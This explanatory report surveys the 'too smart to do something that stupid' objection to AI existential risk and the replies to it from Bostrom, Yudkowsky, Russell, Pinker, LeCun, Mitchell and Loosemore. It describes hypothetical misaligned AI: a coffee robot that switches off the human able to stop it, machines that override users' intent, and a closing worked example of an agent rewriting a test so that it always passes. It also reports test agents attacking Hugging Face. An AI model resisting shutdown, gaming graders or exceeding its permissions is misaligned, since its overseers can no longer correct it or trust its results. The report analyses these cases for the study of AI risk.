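# The "too smart to do something that stupid" objection in public reasoning about AI risk

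## What is the "too smart to do something that stupid" objection?

The "too smart to do something that stupid" objection is a reply to one of the best-known arguments for worrying about artificial intelligence. In that argument, a machine far more capable than any human does enormous harm while pursuing a trivial goal or one its makers never intended. The objection is that a machine intelligent enough to do such harm would be too intelligent to do it.

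Imagine someone telling a friend a story about a company that builds an extremely capable AI to run its paperclip factory. The AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It improves its own abilities, outwits everyone who tries to stop it, and turns the earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and paperclip factories. "That makes no sense," the friend says. "It's clever enough to take over the world, but it never works out that nobody wants that many paperclips? Anything that smart would know better."

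The machine in the story is the paperclip maximiser, the standard example in this debate. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first raised the idea on the Extropians mailing list, an early online forum for futurists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it into academic writing with *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who build a paperclip maximiser because they make a mistake in designing a very powerful machine's goals. Paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody feels strongly about paperclips, as people do about curing cancer or winning wars. The wiki entry accepts the objector's starting point, that the scenario may look "more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence".

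### The ideas behind the example

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom's 2003 definition included "general wisdom" among the fields where it would excel. An objector can fairly ask how a machine wiser than any of us would end up devoted to making paperclips.

A misaligned machine pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish misalignment from accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist getting an AI's help with a pathogen. The objection applies only to misalignment, because the wisdom of a future machine is no reason to worry less about a terrorist using a less wise one.

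A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to another goal. *Orthogonality*, a page of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of one person who learns carpentry because she needs a table and a neighbour who learns it because he enjoys it. Another page, *Instrumental Convergence*, compares agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is paperclips. It takes over the world as a means to that goal, and it harms people out of indifference, not malice.

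In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This report calls that instrumental intelligence, because it is skill at finding means to whatever ends an agent has, without judging those ends. Bostrom claims that more or less any level of such intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He named this claim the orthogonality thesis, and this report calls it goal independence.

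### Five versions of the objection

People mean different things by "it would be too smart for that," and the literature has no settled list of the versions. The closest to a catalogue is *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts objections to AI risk into six categories. Versions of this objection appear in several of them. He files "it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes" under technical objections and "Superintelligence is Benevolence" under ethical ones. The claim that big companies would never release a dangerous product appears only in a closing list of objections for future work. The fivefold division below is this report's own way of ordering the sources. A single speaker may well shift between versions in one conversation.

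The **comprehension version** of the objection is, in everyday words, "If it's so clever, it'll know what I meant." The argument is that a superintelligence would understand people at least as well as we understand one another, and anyone who understands people knows what a request leaves unsaid. So a superintelligence would not act on a misreading of what we asked for.

*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) named the puzzle. The paradox is that "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." The paper's example is an order to make all people happy. A machine might satisfy it by killing everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy, or by surgically fixing a smile on every face. Any person given the order would know that the speaker wanted neither.

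The premise about human understanding is strong, because people fill such gaps constantly. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) retells an old joke in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. We laugh because nobody competent would answer that way. According to the essay, no speaker can list every exception to what they want, so a reasonable listener guesses from context or asks. The objector expects a superintelligence to do this better than any listener before it. The argument as it stands does not address the separate question of whether a machine that knows what we meant would also act on it.

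In the **worth version** of the objection, the machine understands everything but would not keep its goal. The argument is that a superintelligence would reason about what is worth doing at least as well as the wisest humans, who can see that a universe of paperclips is worthless and that killing people to get one is wrong. It would also see this, and would therefore drop the goal.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell came close to making this objection in a 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, when she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes and rejects the same expectation, in which an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on that goal, dismiss it "as being stupid" and come to value all sapient life instead.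 The *Orthogonality* page of the Yudkowsky and Soares companion presents the thesis as an answer to this intuition.

The **self-correction version** of the objection is that a superintelligence could inspect and rewrite its own design, so it would surely recognize a goal system that leads to absurd results as a design fault and repair it, as a good engineer would.

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argued that such a machine would detect the incoherence in its design and modify itself. He was criticizing a scenario in which an AI ordered to make people happy forcibly rewires their brains so that they are content to sit in bottles of dopamine. He pointed out that if a person proposed this, most of us would take it as a sign of insanity. This version resembles the worth version but requires less of the machine, which needs only the ability to debug,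 not moral insight. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as a fault. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of their companion, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI will fix its flaws, but according to its own conception of what a flaw is.

The **competent-designer version** of the objection is about the people who would build a superintelligence. Its proponents argue that building one would take extraordinarily skilled engineers, and that engineers that skilled would test it and put in the obvious safeguards before releasing it, so a machine that would destroy the world would never leave the laboratory.

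The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this objection in a post that Yampolskiy quotes, about a robot that destroys everything between itself and a cup of coffee. LeCun wrote that to build it, we would have to be both "extremely talented engineers" and "extremely stupid and careless engineers".

In the **self-interest version** of the objection, a machine depends on people for things such as electricity, spare parts and repairs, whatever its goals. A superintelligence would foresee that destroying us would mean losing these things, so it wouldn't do it.

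Samuel Butler made an early version of the objection in 1863. He argued that machines could not kill and eat us as we do sheep, because they would need us to help them reproduce, to feed them and to treat them when they were sick. Yampolskiy quotes Butler and collects later arguments like his, including Mark Waser's proposal that we convince superintelligent AIs "that it is in their own self-interest to join ours". Once machines can run power stations and build other machines, they no longer depend on us in the way Butler described, and anyone making the objection needs another reason to think they would be worse off without us.

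### What "stupid" means

Each version of the objection rests on a different idea of stupidity. In the comprehension version, stupidity means misreading an instruction. In the worth version, it means choosing a bad end, however skilfully the machine then pursues it. In the self-correction version, it means overlooking a fault in oneself, and in the self-interest version, it means harming oneself. In the competent-designer version, the engineers would be the stupid ones, however intelligent the machine is.

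Some of these mistakes are failures of instrumental intelligence and some are not. Misreading an instruction is a factual error about what the speaker wanted, and destroying something you depend on is bad planning. Greater intelligence, even in Bostrom's narrow sense, makes both mistakes less likely, and to that extent the objector is right. Choosing a bad end is different, because an agent can predict and plan perfectly in pursuit of a worthless goal. The worth version of the objection therefore needs either a richer notion of intelligence or an argument that instrumental intelligence brings good judgment with it. Overlooking a fault falls in between. If the fault makes the machine worse at getting what it wants, instrumental intelligence is enough to find it and gives the machine a reason to repair it. If the supposed fault is the goal itself, the self-correction version becomes the worth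 version.

So a good reply to one version of the objection can miss another completely. In an appendix to *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky takes up the question of how an AI could be "smart" enough to defeat humanity and "dumb" enough to have such silly aims. He answers that plenty of smart people have aims that look just as arbitrary, such as fame or a great deal of sex. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks intelligence weeds out pointless goals, but it doesn't explain why the machine would misunderstand its instructions, which is what other readers may be wondering.

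Goal independence also addresses only some versions of the objection. It directly addresses the worth version, and the self-correction version when the alleged fault is the goal. It doesn't address the competent-designer version, as its defenders acknowledge. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and implies nothing about how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Arbital likewise leaves open whether any human researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser. Answering someone who trusts the engineers requires evidence about how companies train, test and release their systems. Goal independence doesn't address the self-interest version either, because someone making that objection can accept that the machine's only goal is to make paperclips and still argue that it would make more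 of them with people around.

Many people take the paperclip maximiser, the standard example, to be a machine that somebody told to make paperclips. The comprehension version of the objection has obvious force against that example, because the factory owner surely wanted a sensible number. According to the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky has since explained that he had a different failure in mind, in which the makers try to give the machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. On that reading there was never an instruction about paperclips to misread, so anyone who objects that "it would know what we meant" has to explain why the machine would care.

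### Two objections that often come with it

People often raise the objection alongside two others that work differently. One is that superintelligence is impossible, or too distant to worry about. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon find two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence: that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which we lose control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Someone who thinks superintelligence is out of reach denies the first premise. Someone who says "too smart for that" accepts it, at least for the sake of argument, and finds the machine's intelligence reassuring.

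Doubts about whether or when superintelligence will arrive are easy to find in public discussion of AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning about AI in episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic. Ten speakers made one of the main optimistic arguments, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do such harm, because it is designed rather than evolved. This second argument is easy to confuse with the "too smart to do something that stupid" objection, but it depends on where drives come from and would apply to a machine of any intelligence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which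 reports a survey of AI experts, also includes doubts about the technology. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent wrote: "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

The other companion objection is "we can always just turn it off", which Yampolskiy calls a very common argument among sceptics and lists separately from the one about dumb mistakes. A person who relies on the off switch concedes that the machine might set out to do something terrible, but trusts people to stop it in time. The "too smart" objector thinks the machine would never set out to do it, so no switch is needed. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can foresee every foolish consequence of its own plans can presumably also foresee someone trying to turn it off. If it still has a goal to pursue, it has a reason to prevent that.

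## Who has made the objection in public, and how?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often this objection appears in press coverage of AI risk. The closest is the podcast study by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, which covers only one programme's guests. The people below are therefore examples and can't show how common the objection is. Most are well-known scientists who made the objection in writing and got a written reply, so they are easy to study but probably untypical.

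### Would it mistake a smiley face for a smile?

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love us. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more capable ones as their basic values. By May 2003 Yudkowsky was objecting on SL4, a futurist mailing list, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine just as well as happy people would. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) began his reply by saying that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world.

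Three years later Yudkowsky used the example in a draft book chapter, replacing the mannequins with molecular smiley faces that fill the galaxy. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the story requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". He called these "obvious contradictory assumptions" and pointed out that face recognition systems were already picking out specific people in surveillance video. This is the comprehension version of the objection, but it concerns whether the AI understands a category rather than an instruction.

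Hibbard's complaint was about the machine's competence, and he wasn't denying goal independence. In the same reply, he describes reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and he notes that Yudkowsky separates them too.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, told Hibbard that he had singled him out because Hibbard had published the idea, although "any number of AI researchers" had made similar mistakes. He later gave a fuller answer in *Magical Categories*. He accepts that a machine can easily tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but doubts that it would draw the line around "smile" where we do. Any set of labelled examples fits a vast number of possible categories, and some of those include molecular smileys, which nobody thought to label because nobody had seen one.

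He illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. After training on 100 photographs, it sorted another 100 correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

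That part of the argument is now dated, because image models draw convincing human faces and machines have learned human categories from examples more easily than the tank story suggested. But Yudkowsky had a second argument, which doesn't depend on the machine getting anything wrong. A machine that learned exactly what Hibbard means by a smile could get smiles only by pleasing people while it was weak, but once it was powerful, it could get far more by manufacturing faces. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this, because Hibbard proposed to make the machine value smiles, which were only a stand-in for what he cared about.

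Loosemore (2014) called Hibbard's reply "quite reasonable" in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he called it "the majority lay opinion", though this was his impression rather than a survey result.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar objection to the paperclip example. In an essay about mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) quoted an unnamed writer who had said that a paperclip machine might invent incredible technologies while its decisions remained "just plain dumb". Brooks replied that the prediction itself was dumb, because no such program could exist in the real world. He argued that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would have to understand the problems it was causing them. He accepted that software can have badly chosen objectives, such as advertising programs that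 keep offering you flights to a city after you have bought your ticket, but he saw this as poor design, unrelated to great intelligence.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Brooks two years later in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He doesn't dispute that the machine would understand the problems it causes for people. He argues that if the best plan for reaching a goal causes such problems, whoever set the goal left out something that people value. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but it has no reason to treat them as problems: "They are none of its concern." Russell also calls Brooks's passage the most explicit critique of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but that reads too much into the passage. Brooks was writing about what the program would understand. For that understanding to make the program safe, it would also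 have to care about the problems, and Brooks gives no argument that it would.

### Pinker's "self-refuting" scenarios

The most widely read statement of the objection is probably in the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Bill Gates called his "new favorite book of all time", according to *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. Popular Science published an adaptation, *We're told to fear robots*, the same year. Pinker reused the passage almost word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019).

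Pinker gives the standard examples. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, an AI told to make paperclips uses our bodies as material, and an AI told to make us happy puts us all on dopamine drips. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises. The first is that humans could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet moronic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI could be brilliant enough to rewire our brains and turn one element into another, yet "so imbecilic" that it caused a disaster by misunderstanding something simple. He therefore makes both the competent-designer and comprehension versions of the objection in a single sentence. He adds that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it with a pistol only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

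Pinker accepts goal independence. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He repeats both points in the 2018 and 2019 texts, a few pages before he calls the scenarios self-refuting. He endorsed the idea explicitly in a conversation with Russell, published as Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations…* (2020). There he called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy way" of referring to a distinction between goals and intelligence that goes back to David Hume, who held that reason cannot set our ends.

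Pinker uses Hume's distinction against a different fear, that intelligent machines would want to dominate us. He argues that humans are both clever and domineering because natural selection was a competition and built both traits into the same species, and that a machine we design needn't be domineering.

Pinker uses his definition of intelligence to reject the paperclip maximiser, a scenario that doesn't depend on a machine seeking dominance. He writes that weighing competing goals and finding the action that serves them best isn't an extra feature that engineers could forget to include, because "it is intelligence". On this definition, a machine that floods a town to maintain a reservoir's water level shows a lack of intelligence. In a passage that ArtsJournal reposted as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system that pursued paperclips and was oblivious to every other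 goal would be "artificially stupid".

Pinker can therefore accept goal independence and keep the objection, so explaining Hume to him won't persuade him. But his definition of intelligence doesn't support the objection as fully as he needs, because a machine can weigh conflicting goals only if it has them. If the water level is its one final goal, it faces no conflict when it floods the town, so it hasn't weighed anything badly. It would weigh the town's safety if that were also one of its goals, but Pinker himself says that goals come from outside the intelligence, so somebody would have had to put it there. His argument about the machine then becomes an argument about the people who design it. He more or less says so in the 2020 conversation, where he points out that even a car isn't built only to get from A to B as fast as possible, because we also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic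 converter.

One of Pinker's own examples shows the difficulty. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a June 2022 debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker says that a basketball strategy is intelligent if you are trying to win and stupid if you are trying to throw the game. By that standard, turning a town into paperclips is sensible for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, even though it is stupid for anyone who wants the town.

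Pinker does offer one reason intelligence might lead to decent behaviour, and it is the closest he comes to the worth version. He told Russell that as soon as we need to persuade others, we can't go on claiming that only our own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you", and so we have to grant others what we insist on for ourselves. This is an old and respectable argument in moral philosophy, but it starts from creatures whose interests depend on how others treat them. A machine that could take what it wanted would have much less need to persuade anyone.

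### Would engineers be that careless?

If Pinker's argument rests on trust in the engineers, the most useful public exchange is the one in which AI researchers argued about that trust. In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador repeated the point about dominance in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun 2019), an article for *Scientific American*. They argued that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. When LeCun posted the article online, Russell and several other researchers argued with him in the comments, and a reader preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

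Russell opened with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A human nearby has some chance *p* of switching the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its reward is 1. So it presses the button however small *p* is, with no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

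Zador objected that killing people is risky because they retaliate. In the toy problem, this adds a penalty, *c*, for pressing the button, so the robot presses it only when *p* is greater than *c*. This is a fair correction and a form of the self-interest version of the objection. But it makes our safety depend on our ability to hurt the robot, which offers little protection if the robot is a superintelligence. Zador also suggested armed "protector robots", which Russell found terrifying.

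LeCun said that he fully understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world". He made the competent-designer version of the objection, saying that designers would write safeguards into the machine's objective and keep a way of adding new ones when something unforeseen went wrong. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically, or build a second machine whose only job was to neutralize the first. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will lead to fatalities. He agreed that they would, but asked why we would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, similarly asked why anyone would build a machine that didn't share our values.

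Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and gave the example of social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, answered that the company had stopped doing that several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his point. Facebook had stopped, he argued, because maximizing clicks was the wrong objective, and some very capable people had put that objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

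Russell had the stronger argument in this exchange. LeCun had claimed that only the unbelievably stupid would give a powerful system a bad objective, and his own employer, Facebook, was a counterexample. But the example also supports LeCun's weaker claim that people can correct such mistakes, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective. LeCun expected mistakes with AI as with any new technology, and mentioned that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He ruled out a mistake that nobody could correct. Russell used the coffee robot to argue that people could correct a mistake in a superintelligence only if it let them.

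Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who loosely chaired the discussion, suggested that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. A 99.9% probability of fixing the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador, but perhaps not Russell when the stakes were existential. Bengio also raised a worry that the competent-designer version of the objection leaves out. He asked how, even with good safeguards, we could guarantee that no one would be foolish or greedy enough to leave them off.

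Pinker offers better evidence for trusting engineers than LeCun did in the thread. In the 2019 essay he reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. Russell replied that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so it is odd to cite it as a reason not to point them out. The record is also limited because, by Pinker's own account, governments and engineers achieved those improvements by learning from accident statistics, which works only if an accident leaves people alive to learn from it.

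The quarrel reached the press within weeks. The Next Web (2019) introduced it as a debate about whether AI will "rise up and murder us all", and then explained that the actual subject was instrumental convergence. Neither side was talking about a murderous machine, and the robot in Russell's example has no goal except to deliver the coffee.

### Can intelligence come without common sense?

Melanie Mitchell disagrees with Russell more fundamentally than LeCun does. Her *New York Times* essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) discusses his example of a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. She thinks Russell and Bostrom are imagining a mind that may not be possible, one with all the generality of human intelligence and the speed and precision of a computer,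 but without common sense.

She argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and that its emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. If anyone ever builds a generally intelligent machine, she argues, its objectives will develop along with its other abilities as it lives in human society, rather than simply being inserted. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues those objectives, because general intelligence cannot exist without them. Her argument covers both the comprehension version and the worth version, since the machine would understand that we don't want to die and its values would make it care.

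Mitchell supports this by citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons carry out elaborate calculations, but we can't load numbers into them to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits. The idea is appealing, and it's a useful warning against picturing a superintelligence as a person with a computer's abilities added. But it does little to support her point about values. A machine that couldn't reach its own circuits could still use a calculator, as we do.

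She acknowledges that she "can't prove" her belief that general intelligence can't be isolated from the apparent shortcomings of human thought. In the magazine Discover she put the point more cautiously, saying that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. Russell could agree with that statement and still worry, since it leaves open the possibility that they can be.

The evidence for Mitchell's view comes mainly from one species, humans, and Pinker's argument could weaken it. He argues that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together in humans only because evolution combined them, and that we shouldn't confuse a circuit in a primate's brain with the nature of intelligence. If he is right about aggression, the same could be true of sympathy and social judgment, which also evolved in a social primate. Anyone who claims that a designed machine would lack our vices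 but keep our virtues has to explain why the two cases differ. Neither Pinker nor Mitchell quite makes that claim, but a reader who combined the reassuring parts of both might.

Elon Musk's claim that a curious AI would value humanity is compatible with goal independence, although it resembles the worth version of the objection. Musk, whom Pinker's Popular Science article cites as calling AI "more dangerous than nukes", is talking about a machine with one particular motive, curiosity. He can make the claim without supposing that every sufficiently intelligent machine would come to value us, so it amounts to a proposal about which goal to choose. Curiosity may still be a poor choice, since biologists find fruit flies very interesting and still harm them in experiments.

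### From "it would know better" to "nobody can build it"

Pinker's second argument has always been that the idea of a superintelligence makes little sense. In 2018 he called artificial general intelligence "barely coherent" and wrote that, as far as he knew, no projects to build it existed. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT replace human writers?* (February 2023), the interviewer asked him about OpenAI's stated goal of building artificial general intelligence.

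In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker relied mostly on the second argument. There are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, he wrote, so there will be no all-purpose superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If most of us would call that superintelligent, he argued, the concept makes sense, and whether anyone can build such an AI is an engineering question. Pinker replied that Einstein was no genius in many areas, including world politics, and that thinking faster wouldn't speed up the experiments.

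Aaronson's example is a good answer to the charge that superintelligence is meaningless. It doesn't bear on the "too smart" objection, because a simulated Einstein would presumably have Einstein's values, and Aaronson himself says that these AIs "still don't optimize arbitrary goals". Pinker returned to the objection only near the end, in a list of misconceptions about AI risk. One was the scenario in which somebody gives a future AI a "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer. The argument continued in a second round that July, which Aaronson (2022) introduced in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, and in emails that Hanania later published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

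The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport relies only on doubts about whether superintelligent AI is feasible. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. Several Anthropic employees said online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. He wrote that we have no idea how to build such machines and don't even know whether they are possible. The labs' answer is that their models will work it out by programming better versions of themselves, which he dismissed as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

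In the essay, Newport disputes the premise that a superintelligence will exist. He doesn't say that one would be too smart to kill us, or that the scenario contradicts itself. Several commenters took the same approach. One argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that superintelligent machines are impossible, and another complained that the news stories never explain how an AI with no physical presence would destroy all our crops. A third thought Newport's position was hard to reconcile with the pace of progress during 2026. One essay and its comments can't show that sceptics in general have changed their argument, especially as Pinker was using both arguments in 2018.

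Newport does disagree with LeCun and Pinker about the engineers. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newport says OpenAI took a fairly common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released the agents into "poorly fenced digital wilds" because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He calls this negligent, and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that at least one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge.

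## If the machine understands what we meant, why would it not do it?

Loosemore made the fullest argument that understanding would be enough. In 2014 he argued that the story of the AI with the dopamine drip, which he calls the "maverick nanny", depends on a hidden assumption about how the machine thinks, and that no superintelligent machine could think that way.

### Loosemore's case for a machine that repairs itself

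Loosemore believes that people who tell such stories imagine every future AI as what he calls a Canonical Logical AI. This machine stores its knowledge as symbols that stand for things in the world, and uses rules of logic to combine them into statements that it treats as more or less true. Its goals are statements of the same kind. A formula scores every possible state of the world, and the machine does whatever it expects to lead to the highest score.

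He then claims that this design comes with a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which means that once the machine has reached a conclusion, nothing in the wider context can make it think again. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example, and that they are therefore challenging its dopamine plan. According to Loosemore, the story makes sense only if the nanny answers, "I don't care."

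A superintelligence would know how easily it could be wrong, though. Many of its abstract symbols would have no clear meaning, and new information could overturn its beliefs. It would lack the resources to finish its calculations, so some of its conclusions would depend on where it happened to stop. Loosemore thinks it "beggars belief" that an intelligent system could know all this about itself and still behave as if it were infallible.

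Loosemore offers another design, which he calls swarm relaxation. The machine has many small parts, most of which need not represent anything in particular, and they keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many loose constraints as they can. Its motives work the same way, so they take in a lot of context and don't depend on one badly worded sentence. Loosemore counts people as swarm relaxation intelligences, so by his tally there are about seven billion of them and no logical machines that work at a human level.

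In the last step, the self-correction version of the objection, Loosemore argues that even if someone built the logical machine, it would escape the contradiction by turning itself into a swarm relaxation system. It would also protect its "checking code", which compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. He stresses that the machine would only need to be consistent, not share human morality.

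Loosemore was right to doubt the logical design. Today's language models are neural networks, which grew out of the connectionist research he cites, and nobody wrote their knowledge into them as a list of statements. They are also very good with context. If his argument is sound, they should be much less likely than the logical machine to do something they know their makers didn't want.

The weak point is the conversation with the nanny, where the programmers confuse the complaint that the nanny's reasoning can go wrong with the complaint that the drip isn't what they intended. A machine that doubts its own reasoning has grounds to check whether the drip will produce the brain states it is aiming for, and it may check carefully and find that the drip will. But the machine can also be certain that the programmers intended something else and keep pursuing those brain states without contradicting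 itself.

Humans, Loosemore's own seven billion examples, can understand the process that made them and feel no need to serve it. A technical agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, and that people who learn this don't start to find contraceptives abhorrent.

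### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had already answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument in 2013. Loosemore had said that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a forced dopamine drip would be too confused to know which end of a weapon to point at an enemy, so it would never become powerful. Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would understand a wish, probably better than the person making it. His answer is known by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." When a genie in a story ruins a wish, we assume it is stupid, weak or malicious, and forget that it might have other aims. Loosemore's argument doesn't rely on the view, held by some philosophers, that grasping a moral truth is enough to move any rational mind.

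One obvious remedy is to tell the machine to work out what we really want and then do it. Bensinger replied that programmers have to build that instruction into an early version of the machine, when neither they nor the machine fully understand what it means. Their imperfect understanding, he wrote, remains "the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions". The finished machine could tell them what they should have written, but by then they have already written something else. If they made the early version care about their true intentions, it would correct its own departures from them, much as Loosemore expects. Bensinger agrees that this would be a solution, but he thinks that finding it is the whole problem.

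Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the checking code. Yudkowsky had called checking with the programmers an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximize their satisfaction might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine required to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. His question is a good one, because a rule to ask first is different from a goal of getting a yes. But a clever machine can follow the rule exactly and still phrase the question in whatever way is most likely to get a yes. The rule protects people only if the engineers also build the machine to care about the reason for it.

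### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how an AI can know what a user wants without caring about it. An AI agent has to repair a faulty program. An automatic grader will run a test and score the result, and the user who asked for the repair will score it too. The agent is considering two plans and correctly predicts both scores for each plan.

| Plan | Grader's score | User's score |
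|---|---|---|
| Repair the program honestly | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Rewrite the test so that it always passes | 1.00 | 0.05 |

If the agent ranks plans by the grader's score alone, it will rewrite the test even though it knows the user will be furious, because that plan scores 1.00 and the alternative scores 0.90. A more intelligent agent might predict the user's reaction in more detail, but it would make the same choice because the ranking doesn't use that prediction.

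Now suppose the agent also counts the user's score, multiplied by a weight *w*. The honest repair is then worth 0.90 + 0.95*w*, and rewriting the test is worth 1.00 + 0.05*w*. The honest repair is worth more when 0.90*w* is greater than 0.10, or when *w* is above about 0.11. With a weight of 0.05, the honest repair totals 0.9475 and rewriting the test totals 1.0025, so the agent still cheats although it cares a little about the user. With a weight of 0.2, the totals are 1.09 and 1.01, so it makes the honest repair.

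The self-correction version of the objection assumes that the agent can rewrite itself. An agent with a weight of zero would fix any bug that lowered its scores from the grader, but it has no reason to give itself a higher weight. A version of itself that cared about the user would score 0.90 on this task instead of 1.00, which is worse by the agent's current standard.

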